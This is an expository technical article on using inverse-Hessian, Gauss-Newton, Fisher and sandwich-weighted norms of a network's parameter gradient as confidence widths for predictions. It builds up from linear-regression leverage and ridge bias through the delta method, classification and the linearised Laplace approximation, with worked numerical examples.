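# Inverse-Hessian and Fisher-weighted norms as confidence widths for neural-network predictions

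## The confidence width in linear regression

An inverse-Hessian or Fisher-weighted norm estimates how far noise in the training data could have shifted a model's prediction at a particular input. The Hessian and the Fisher information are closely related matrices that describe how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the model's parameters move away from their trained values. The norm is larger when the prediction depends on combinations of parameters that can change a lot with little effect on the fit, because noise could have shifted those combinations further.

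Interest in the norm comes mostly from neural networks, which return a number for any input, however little it resembles their training data, with no measure of uncertainty. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear $\ell^2$-regularized least squares*, note that a user with an estimate of uncertainty could collect more data where it is high, or decline to use the model there. Such an estimate is usually a confidence width, which is half the length of an interval meant to contain the true value at a given input with a stated probability. For example, a prediction of 3 with a width of 0.2 gives the interval from 2.8 to 3.2.

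The formula for networks generalises a much older one from linear regression, where a few lines of algebra prove it.

### Least squares and the variance of a prediction

Linear regression starts from training data: $n$ pairs, each made of an input $x_i$ (a list of $d$ numbers) and a label $Y_i$ (the number to predict). The model assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus label noise,

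$$Y_i = x_i^\top \theta^\star + \varepsilon_i .$$

The vector $\theta^\star$ holds the true weights, which nobody knows. The noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and they are independent of one another. Least squares estimates $\theta^\star$ by the vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises the average squared gap between labels and predictions. Setting the derivative of that average to zero gives

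$$\hat\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i Y_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

If the training inputs have mean zero, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. It is invertible only if the inputs span all $d$ dimensions.

How wrong is the prediction $x^\top\hat\theta$ at a new input $x$? Substituting the model for $Y_i$ into the formula for $\hat\theta$ makes the true weights cancel, and only noise remains:

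$$x^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^\star = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad a_i = \frac1n\, x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i .$$

So the error is a weighted sum of the $n$ noise terms, with weights that depend on the inputs alone. Its mean is zero. Variances of independent terms add, so the variance of the error is $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$. Writing the sum out produces $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}$ in the middle, which collapses to a single inverse:

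$$\operatorname{Var}(x^\top\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\; x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x .$$

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives the same result from the covariance of the whole parameter vector, $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $X^\top X = n\Sigma$.

For a vector $v$ and a positive semi-definite matrix $A$ (one for which $v^\top A v$ is never negative), the weighted norm is $\|v\|_A = \sqrt{v^\top A v}$. In that notation the standard error of the prediction, meaning the square root of its variance, is

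$$\frac{\sigma\,\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{\sqrt n} .$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the error is too, and 1.96 times the standard error is a confidence width at the 95% level. This interval is for the true mean $x^\top\theta^\star$. An interval for a new noisy label at $x$ must be wider, because the label's noise adds variance $\sigma^2$.

The formula does not contain the labels, so given the inputs and a value for $\sigma$, we can compute every width before collecting any labels.

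### Two equally long inputs

Suppose the two coordinates of an input are a person's height and arm span, both standardised to mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.9. Take $n = 100$ people and $\sigma = 1$. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,1)$ is a tall person with long arms, and $(1,-1)$ is a tall person with short arms. Both vectors have length 1.41. Each of their coordinates, taken alone, is perfectly ordinary, one standard deviation from the mean. The widths are nothing like equal, though:

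| Input | Ordinary length | Squared norm $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ | Standard error | 95% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1.41 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| $(3,3)$ | 4.24 | 9.47 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The input $(1,-1)$ is unusual in how its coordinates combine. Among the training inputs, the difference between the two coordinates has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$ and standard deviation 0.45. The difference for $(1,-1)$ is 2, about four and a half standard deviations out. The sum of the coordinates has variance 3.8, so $(1,1)$, whose sum is also 2, is about one standard deviation out. Each input's weighted norm is this number of standard deviations, 4.47 for $(1,-1)$ and 1.03 for $(1,1)$.

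The third row of the table shows that the norm depends on direction as well as distance from the centre of the data. The input $(3,3)$ is three times as far out as $(1,-1)$ but gets a narrower interval, because the training inputs vary a lot along the direction of $(3,3)$ and so determine the slope there well. Doubling $x$ in any direction doubles the width, but the width per unit length differs by direction, here by a factor of $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, between the best-covered direction and the worst.

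The norm is also more practical than Euclidean distance because it doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. Measuring arm span in inches instead of centimetres changes the Euclidean distances in the data but not $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, because the changes in $x$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ cancel. Ding sets an exercise to show the corresponding fact for the training inputs, that any invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change the fitted values.

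For correlation $\rho$, the squared norm of $(1,-1)$ is $2/(1-\rho)$, which is 200 at $\rho = 0.99$ and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. The formula breaks down at $\rho = 1$, where every training input lies on one line. The labels then carry no information about the difference between the two weights, so infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well.

### Leverage

Statisticians met the same quantity from another side, while checking which observations have the most pull on a fitted line. The leverage of training example $i$ is

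$$h_{ii} = \frac1n\,x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i ,$$

the squared norm of its input divided by $n$. It equals the amount by which the fitted value at $x_i$ moves when the label $Y_i$ rises by one unit. The variance of that fitted value is $\sigma^2 h_{ii}$. So an input at which the fit follows its own label closely is also an input at which the prediction is uncertain, and for one reason: few other examples bear on it.

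Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $d$, the number of parameters. Their average is therefore $d/n$, and the average squared norm over the training inputs is $d$. In the height and arm-span example that average is 2. The data cover the input $(1,1)$ better than a typical training input, while the squared norm of $(1,-1)$ is ten times the average. Because leverages are at most 1, the variance of a prediction at a training input never exceeds $\sigma^2$, but at a new input it can be arbitrarily large.

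A small training error at an input does not imply a narrow confidence width there. The residual, the label minus the fitted value, has variance $\sigma^2(1-h_{ii})$, which shrinks as the leverage $h_{ii}$ grows. An isolated example has high leverage and pulls the fit towards itself, so its residual is small even though the standard error of its fitted value is large.

*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) converts leverage into a number a doctor might tell a patient. The effective sample size is the number of people with exactly the same input whose outcomes one would have to average to get a standard error as small as the model's. In linear regression it equals $n$ divided by the squared norm. For the two people above, it is 95 for $(1,1)$ and 5 for $(1,-1)$, from the same 100 observations. The paper's example uses 1,214 heart-attack patients, of whom 28 were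 in shock on arrival at hospital. In a linear model with age and shock as inputs, the effective sample size for the patients in shock ranged from 25.2 to 28.0, so the other 1,186 patients contribute almost nothing to the estimated level for someone in shock.

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, give the clearest example of this counting. When a model divides the input space into non-overlapping bins and fits one constant per bin with no penalty on the weights, the variance of a prediction in bin $i$ is $\sigma^2/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of training inputs in that bin. For smoother models, they found that the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs, but only where the density is high. They also proved that adding a training point never widens the error bar anywhere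 if the features stay fixed.

### Ridge regression, point variance and bias

Strongly correlated inputs make least squares erratic, and the usual cure is ridge regression, which *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2024) traces to Hoerl in 1959. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, with $\lambda > 0$, to half the average squared error. The solution keeps its form, but with $\lambda$ times the identity matrix $I$ added to the covariance:

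$$\hat\theta = \Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_iY_i, \qquad \Sigma_\lambda = \Sigma + \lambda I .$$

The added term $\lambda I$ is called damping. It ensures that the inverse exists even when the training inputs miss some directions, and in those directions $\lambda$ alone determines the size of the norm. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes Marquardt's interpretation that ridge regression is least squares on the real data plus fictitious observations whose labels are all zero. With $n = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this means adding one fictitious input of length $\sqrt{10}$ along each coordinate axis, with label 0.

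Made-up data steady the estimate and also pull it off target. To keep the two effects apart, imagine repeating the whole experiment with the same inputs and fresh label noise. The prediction at $x$ would vary around some average $\mathbb E[x^\top\hat\theta]$. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori split the total error accordingly:

$$|x^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^\star| \;\le\; \underbrace{|x^\top\hat\theta - \mathbb E[x^\top\hat\theta]|}_{\text{point variance}} + \underbrace{|\mathbb E[x^\top\hat\theta] - x^\top\theta^\star|}_{\text{bias}} .$$

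Point variance, in their usage, is the random deviation of the fitted prediction from its average over fresh draws of the label noise (a deviation, despite the name). Bias is the difference between that average prediction and the true value, and no number of fresh draws will reveal it. Least squares on a correct linear model has no bias. For ridge regression, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb E[x^\top\hat\theta] = x^\top\theta^\star - \lambda\,x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\theta^\star ,$$

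so the size of the bias is $\lambda\,|x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\theta^\star|$. (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori write $\Sigma$ for the matrix with the damping already in it.) The variance becomes $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\Sigma\,\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}x$, which is never larger than $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}x$. Using the simpler expression therefore errs on the side of a wide interval, as far as the noise is concerned.

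The bias can easily be the larger part of the error. In the height and arm-span example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and true weights $\theta^\star = (1,0)$, the true value at $(1,-1)$ is 1. Ridge regression cuts the standard error there from 0.45 to 0.22, but it also halves the average prediction to 0.5. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the ridge prediction contains the true value only about 39% of the time, and the wider interval based on $\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}$ contains it about 70% of the time. If the true weights were $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead, the bias at $(1,-1)$ would be zero.

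The inputs do not determine which of those two situations holds, because the bias depends on $\theta^\star$, the parameter that the regression estimates. For this reason, *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* calls it fundamentally challenging to build confidence intervals from a ridge estimate without first correcting the bias. Collecting more data does not help either if $\lambda$ is held fixed, because the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ while the bias approaches a constant.

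### What makes the linear result exact

The derivation of the width was short because it relied on four conditions, and each of them can fail in practice.

One assumption is that the features are fixed. The model need not be linear in the raw input, because the algebra stays the same when $x$ is replaced by any list of functions of it, such as powers or bumps at chosen places. Williams and colleagues note that for such models the error-bar formula is exact and independent of the labels. But the functions must be chosen without using the labels, because otherwise the weights $a_i$ would themselves depend on the noise they multiply. Even a mild departure from linearity makes the error bars depend on the labels. In logistic regression, which predicts a probability by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, Thomassen and colleagues found effective sample sizes above 1,214 for some patients,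 more than the number of people in the study. These were young patients with a predicted risk of death close to zero, where the curve is flat and adjusting the weights barely changes the output.

The model must also be correct, meaning that the true average label is a linear function of the features. *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (2022) calls such a model "well-specified". Suppose the true average label is $x^2$ and we fit a straight line to data with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted line is close to $x - \tfrac16$, which is a decent fit in that range, but at $x = 2$ it predicts about 1.83 when the truth is 4. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 observations, the 95% width at $x = 2$ is only about 0.10, while the prediction is off by more than 2. The width does grow away from the data, as it should, but its formula assumes that the true average label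 is still linear there.

A third condition is that the noise variance is known and the same everywhere. An unknown $\sigma$ is a small problem when $n$ is much larger than $d$, since the residuals give a good estimate of it and the multiplier 1.96 rises only slightly. Noise that varies between regions is a bigger problem. Williams and colleagues describe a data set with many points in one region and a single point in another. The region with many points dominates the estimate of $\sigma$. If the noise there is low, the model also gives a narrow error bar around the single point, although one observation is no evidence that the noise around it is low.

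Finally, the inputs must be fixed in advance. According to *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011), least squares is unbiased when the inputs are fixed but, in general, not when they are drawn at random. Ding treats fixed inputs as an inessential assumption because one can always condition on the observed inputs. Conditioning is enough if the linear model is correct, unless each input is chosen using earlier labels, as in an algorithm that explores. The inputs then depend on the noise, and the widths need a separate proof.

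### The same ingredients for a neural network

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$ and a long vector $\theta$ of $p$ parameters. It alternates multiplication by matrices of parameters with a simple non-linear function $a$ applied to each coordinate. With one hidden layer it reads

$$f(x;\theta) = w^\top a(Wx),$$

where $\theta$ collects all the entries of the matrix $W$ and the vector $w$. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori used a network of this shape with 1,024 hidden units in some of their experiments, which for a ten-dimensional input means more than ten thousand parameters.

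The parameter gradient at $x$ is the vector of derivatives of the prediction with respect to each parameter, taken at the trained values $\hat\theta$:

$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta).$$

The gradient measures how much the prediction at $x$ would change if each parameter moved a little. For a network with two parameters, $f(x;\theta) = \theta_2\max(0,\theta_1 x)$, the settings $\theta = (2,3)$ and $\theta = (1,6)$ both predict 6 at $x = 1$, but their gradients there are $(3,2)$ and $(6,1)$. A network's gradient therefore depends on the parameter values training reached as well as on the input.

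The training loss measures the misfit on the training data. For squared error it is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(x_i;\theta) - Y_i\bigr)^2 ,$$

and the Hessian $H$ is the $p\times p$ matrix of its second derivatives,

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k} ,$$

evaluated at $\hat\theta$. The Hessian describes curvature. In a direction where it is large, a small step away from $\hat\theta$ soon spoils the fit; where it is near zero, the parameters can drift some way before the loss changes noticeably.

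Weight decay is the ridge penalty under another name. Training minimises

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The name comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient. With the penalty, each step first multiplies the parameters by $1-\eta\lambda$, so they decay towards zero unless the gradient of the data-fit term offsets the shrinkage.

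A local minimum of $L_\lambda$ is a parameter vector $\hat\theta$ with no better vector in its immediate neighbourhood. The gradient of $L_\lambda$ vanishes there, which means

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta) + \lambda\hat\theta = 0 .$$

Ridge regression has exactly one such point. A network generally has many, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started.

For the linear model $f(x;\theta) = x^\top\theta$, the parameter gradient is $x$ for every $\theta$, and the Hessian of the training loss is $\Sigma$. In the published version of their paper, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) therefore present their norm for networks as a generalisation of the linear one.

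## Replacing the input by the network's gradient

In linear regression, moving the weights from $\theta^\star$ to $\hat\theta$ changes the prediction at $x$ by exactly $x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$. A network's prediction is nonlinear in its parameters, but for a small enough move it changes by approximately $g(x)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters. The asymptotic normality of the maximum-likelihood estimate gives an approximate covariance for $\hat\theta$, and the delta method uses $g(x)$ to convert that covariance into a standard error for the prediction.

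### The delta method

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) discusses forecasting ten-year survival from a model of one-year survival. Suppose the model puts a patient's chance of surviving a year at 0.95, with a standard error of 0.01, and the chance is the same every year. The ten-year chance is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The derivative of $p^{10}$ at $p = 0.95$ is about 6.3, so a small error in the one-year chance becomes an error about 6.3 times as large in the ten-year chance. The standard error of the ten-year chance is therefore about 0.063. This calculation uses the delta method, which replaces the function by its tangent and multiplies the standard error by the slope.

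With many parameters, the tangent is the first-order Taylor expansion of the prediction,

$$f(x;\hat\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^\star) + g(x)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star),$$

and this step is the linearisation of the network. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of $\hat\theta$ over fresh draws of the label noise, the variance of the prediction is approximately $g(x)^\top C\,g(x)$.

### The covariance of the estimated parameters

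To find $C$, assume that the labels follow $Y_i = f(x_i;\theta^\star)+\varepsilon_i$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the parameter vector under which the observed labels are most probable. For this kind of noise it is the least-squares fit, so the gradient of the training loss vanishes there. Expanding that gradient around $\theta^\star$ gives

$$0 = \nabla L(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla L(\theta^\star) + H(\hat\theta-\theta^\star), \qquad \nabla L(\theta^\star) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\, g(x_i).$$

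Solving for the parameter error,

$$\hat\theta-\theta^\star \approx H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\, g(x_i).$$

The error is again a weighted sum of noise terms, as it was in linear regression. Its covariance is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}H^{-1}GH^{-1}$, where

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top$$

is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which takes the place of $\Sigma$. For a correct model and large $n$, $H$ is close to $G$, and the covariance collapses to $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}G^{-1}$.

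The general theorem uses the Fisher information $F$, the expected outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood. It measures how sharply an average observation distinguishes the true parameters from nearby ones. For Gaussian noise, $F = G/\sigma^2$ per observation. Asymptotic normality is the statement that

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal N(0, F^{-1})$$

in distribution as $n$ grows. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trace this result back to Ronald Fisher. Combined with the delta method, it gives

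$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(x;\hat\theta)\bigr) \approx \frac1n\, g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, g(x)^\top G^{-1} g(x).$$

The standard error is $\sigma\,\|g(x)\|_{G^{-1}}/\sqrt n$. For a linear model, $g(x)=x$ and $G=\Sigma$. Both Taylor expansions are then exact, and the standard error is the same as in the previous section.

The theorem assumes that the model is correct, the estimate converges to $\theta^\star$, the Fisher information is invertible, and $n$ grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. Large networks violate most of these assumptions, which is one reason Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori looked for a bound that holds at finite $n$.

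### An exponential curve

The smallest interesting case has one parameter. Let $f(x;\theta)=e^{\theta x}$, so that $g(x)=x\,e^{\theta x}$, and suppose that 100 observations at $x=1$ with noise $\sigma = 0.1$ give the estimate $\hat\theta=0.5$. Then $g(1)=1.65$, $G=g(1)^2=2.72$, and the standard error of $\hat\theta$ is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{100\times 2.72}} = 0.0061.$$

At $x=2$ the gradient is $2e = 5.44$, so the prediction of 2.72 has a standard error of $5.44\times 0.0061=0.033$. A model $f(x;\theta)=\theta x$ with the same inputs and noise has a standard error of 0.020 at $x=2$. Both models have a standard error of 0.010 at $x=1$, where the data are.

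The linear model's standard error doubles from $x=1$ to $x=2$ because the input doubles. The exponential model's standard error more than doubles, because the same error in $\theta$ also moves a steeper part of the curve. At $x=4$ it is 0.179, against 0.040 for the linear model. But the exponential model does not always have the larger standard error away from the data. At $x=-2$ its standard error is only 0.0045, against 0.020 for the linear model, because the curve is nearly flat there for any plausible $\theta$. Whether such a small standard error is justified depends on whether the true function is exponential.

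Unlike in linear regression, the widths depend on the labels. If different labels at the same inputs had given $\hat\theta=1$, the standard error at $x=2$ would have been 0.054.

Linearisation barely changes the interval in this example. The 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from 0.488 to 0.512, and passing its ends through $e^{2\theta}$ gives an interval from 2.654 to 2.784. The delta method gives 2.654 to 2.783. With ten times the noise and four observations, the two intervals would no longer agree, and the delta-method interval would include negative values, which $e^{2\theta}$ cannot take.

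### The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The derivation above used $H$ and $G$ almost interchangeably. Differentiating the squared loss twice shows what separates them:

$$H = G + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(f(x_i;\hat\theta)-Y_i\bigr)\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i;\hat\theta).$$

The sum on the right, called the residual term, multiplies each training error by the curvature of the network's output with respect to the parameters. The two matrices are equal for a linear model because its output has no such curvature.

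The residual term is small when the network fits the data closely. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between $H$ and $G$ using the size of the residuals and the largest curvature of the network's output. The gap is zero if the network reproduces every label. The term is also small when the model is correct and $n$ is large, even though the residuals do not shrink, because they are then mostly noise, as often positive as negative, and their products with the curvatures average out. If the network cannot represent the true function, the residuals follow a pattern, and the term can persist however much data one collects.

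The two-parameter network $f(x;\theta)=\theta_2\max(0,\theta_1x)$ shows what can go wrong. Its output is piecewise linear in the input, but it contains the product $\theta_1\theta_2$, which is curved in the parameters. At $\theta=(2,3)$ it predicts 6 for $x=1$. If the only training label is 5, then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}9&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}9&7\\7&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $G$ are 13 and 0, while those of $H$ are 13.9 and $-0.9$. Because $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, $v^\top H^{-1}v$ is negative for some vectors $v$, and a standard error computed from it would be the square root of a negative number.

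At an exact local minimum of the regularised loss $L_\lambda$, the damped Hessian $H+\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalues, but training rarely ends exactly at such a minimum. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) trained sixteen copies of a network with 93,322 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random starting point. The damped Hessian still had negative eigenvalues on average, and its smallest eigenvalues varied greatly between copies.

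$G$ can't have this problem, because $v^\top Gv$ is an average of squares. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that contributions to $G$ from different examples can never cancel, so a subset of the data estimates $G$ more reliably than it estimates $H$. These are good reasons to prefer $G$ in practice, but they concern stability and do not show that $G$ gives a more accurate width when the residual term is large.

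### The Fisher information and its empirical namesake

If the network is smooth in its parameters, the Fisher information $F$ also equals the expected Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, with the expectation taken over labels drawn from the model. Soen and Sun, in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, warn that this equality fails for networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$, although the outer-product definition still works. The ordinary Hessian uses the observed labels instead. With squared loss, the two differ by the residual term, which drops out of $F$ because labels drawn from the model have residuals with mean zero, leaving only $G/\sigma^2$.

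A good deal of software computes something else under the name of Fisher. The empirical Fisher takes the outer products of the gradients at the observed labels,

$$\hat F = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\bigl(Y_i-f(x_i;\hat\theta)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^4}\; g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top .$$

Computing $\hat F$ takes almost no extra work, since training already needs those gradients. If the model is correct, including its noise, the squared residuals average $\sigma^2$ and $\hat F$ approaches $F$ as $n$ grows. Kunstner and colleagues argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also stress that $\hat F$, despite being called the "empirical Fisher", is not a sampling estimate of $F$, because the training labels do not come from the model's distribution. Some statisticians use the same name for the matrix that machine-learning authors call the Fisher.

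Martens gives a small counterexample that was meant for optimisation but applies equally to confidence widths. The model is $f=\theta$, with one observation of label 0 and noise variance 1. The Fisher information is 1 everywhere, which correctly gives a standard error of 1. The empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is zero at the best fit, so its inverse gives an infinite width.

A similar but weaker effect occurs in any flexible model. An isolated training example has high leverage and therefore a small residual, so it contributes little to $\hat F$ even though it may be the only evidence about its region.

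### The sandwich

The covariance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}H^{-1}GH^{-1}$ appeared in the derivation before $H$ and $G$ merged. Statisticians call a matrix of this shape a sandwich. With weight decay it becomes $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}M$, where

$$M = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,G\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

is the matrix in the finite-sample theorem of Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori. The weighted norm $\|g(x)\|_M$ is the sandwich norm. If $H=G$ and there is no damping, $M$ is just $G^{-1}$. They also show that at the true parameters, with $\lambda$ tending to zero in a suitable way, the expected squared sandwich norm exceeds the squared inverse-Fisher norm by at most a term of order $1/n$.

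Because $G$ contains no residuals, $M$ still relies on the noise having constant variance. The robust sandwich, $H^{-1}\bigl(\sigma^4\hat F\bigr)H^{-1}$, drops that assumption by putting the observed squared residuals in the middle. The factors of $\sigma$ cancel.

A linear example separates the candidates. Take the model $\theta x$ with 50 observations at $x=1$ and 50 at $x=2$. The noise has standard deviation 0.5 at one of these inputs and 0.1 at the other, but the analyst assumes constant noise and so uses the pooled variance $\sigma^2=0.13$. The standard errors at $x=2$, with squared residuals at their expected values, are:

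| Matrix | $n$ times the estimated variance | More noise at $x=2$ | More noise at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| Hessian, Gauss-Newton or Fisher | $\sigma^2 g^\top G^{-1}g$ | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Sandwich $M$, undamped | $\sigma^2 g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$ | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Empirical Fisher | $g^\top\hat F^{-1}g$ | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Robust sandwich | $\sigma^4 g^\top H^{-1}\hat FH^{-1}g$ | 0.057 | 0.030 |

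The empirical Fisher moves the standard error in the wrong direction in both cases. Large residuals at an input should make the estimate less certain, but they enlarge $\hat F$ and so shrink its inverse. The robust sandwich has the same residuals in its middle factor, which is not inverted, so it gives the correct standard error.

Uneven noise is a milder form of misspecification than a model with the wrong shape. When the shape is wrong, the sandwich can still describe how much the fit would vary from one data set to the next, but not how far the fit is from the truth. The straight line fitted to $x^2$ earlier was off by more than 2 at $x=2$, and no choice of matrix fixes that error.

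Schmitt and colleagues interpret the robust sandwich in a way that does not require the model to be correct. If the weight of one training example is reduced slightly and the parameters settle again, the prediction changes. The variance of these changes across examples, suitably scaled, is the robust sandwich variance. The argument requires only that training has converged to a local minimum with an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives. Under this interpretation, the variance measures how much the prediction depends on individual examples, which is weaker than a confidence width.

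Nilsen and colleagues compared the Hessian, the empirical Fisher and the robust sandwich, all with damping, on their digit classifier and on a 122,570-parameter classifier of small photographs. The uncertainties from the three matrices had squared correlations close to 1 and differed only by a constant factor. *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap* (2021) therefore used only the empirical Fisher.

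That is reassuring for ranking inputs by uncertainty, but a confidence width also needs the right constant. Some of the agreement also came from the method itself, because they computed only the 1,500 largest eigenvalues for the digit network and gave all the remaining directions a common value close to $\lambda$. Still, most of the uncertainty on test images came from the directions they computed, so the common value can't explain all of the agreement.

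### Classification

A classifier for two classes outputs a number $z=f(x;\theta)$, the logit, and converts it into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of its observed class. The second derivative of this loss in $z$ is $p(1-p)$, whichever class the example belongs to. The Gauss-Newton matrix therefore becomes

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top .$$

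Each outer product is now weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output. With several classes, $g(x_i)$ becomes a matrix $J_i$ with one row per logit, and the term for example $i$ is $J_i^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top)J_i$, where $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities. The curvature does not depend on the label, so averaging it over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged, and $G$ equals the Fisher information. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) derives this equality for both squared error and the classification loss.

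The equality holds only if we treat the conversion from logits to probabilities as part of the loss. If we treat that conversion and the selection of the observed class's probability as part of the network, the Gauss-Newton formula gives the empirical Fisher instead. Kunstner and colleagues reject this common justification for the empirical Fisher because the resulting matrix loses the approximation guarantee.

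The weight is 0.25 for an example with $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 for one with $p=0.99$, so an example that the network classifies confidently adds about 1/25 as much information about the logit. The simplest check uses a classifier that gives every input the same logit. With 100 observations and $p=0.99$, the formula gives the logit a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100\times0.0099}=1.005$. Applying the delta method again, we multiply this by the slope $p(1-p)$ to get the standard error of the probability, 0.00995, which is exactly the textbook $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a proportion.

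So the logit is very uncertain while the probability hardly changes. Nilsen and colleagues saw the same effect in their networks, where uncertainty plotted against the predicted probability forms an arch, lowest near 0 and 1. Low uncertainty in the probability may therefore mean only that the S-shaped curve is flat there. It is also safer to build the interval on the logit scale and convert its endpoints to probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.932 to 0.999, whereas the interval built directly on the probability scale extends above 1.

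### The Bayesian route

Much of the machine-learning literature arrives at nearly the same formula from a different starting point. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the parameters before any data, and updates it to a posterior. Suppose the prior makes the parameters independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

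$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\,L_\lambda(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2},$$

so training with weight decay searches for the most probable parameter vector.

The posterior of a network is far too complicated to write down. The Laplace approximation replaces it by a Gaussian centred at $\hat\theta$ with the same curvature at that point, which means a covariance of $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. According to Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, David MacKay first applied it to neural networks in 1992. Linearising the prediction gives the variance

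$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\;g(x)^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x),$$

which contains the squared inverse-curvature norm. Most current versions use $G$ in place of $H$.

Drawing parameter vectors from the Gaussian and running the original network with each, without linearising it, often gives poor predictions. In the two-parameter network at $\theta=(2,3)$, the step $(2,-3)$ is perpendicular to the gradient $(3,2)$ at $x=1$, so $G$ does not penalise it and only the prior limits its length. The full step leads to $\theta=(4,0)$, where the original network predicts 0 instead of 6, while the linearised network still predicts 6. Raha and colleagues credit Foong and colleagues (2019) with proposing the linearised Laplace approximation to cure the severe underfitting that such draws produce. Immer and colleagues (2021) argued that predictions should come from the linearised network because the Gaussian is its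 exact posterior once $G$ replaces $H$.

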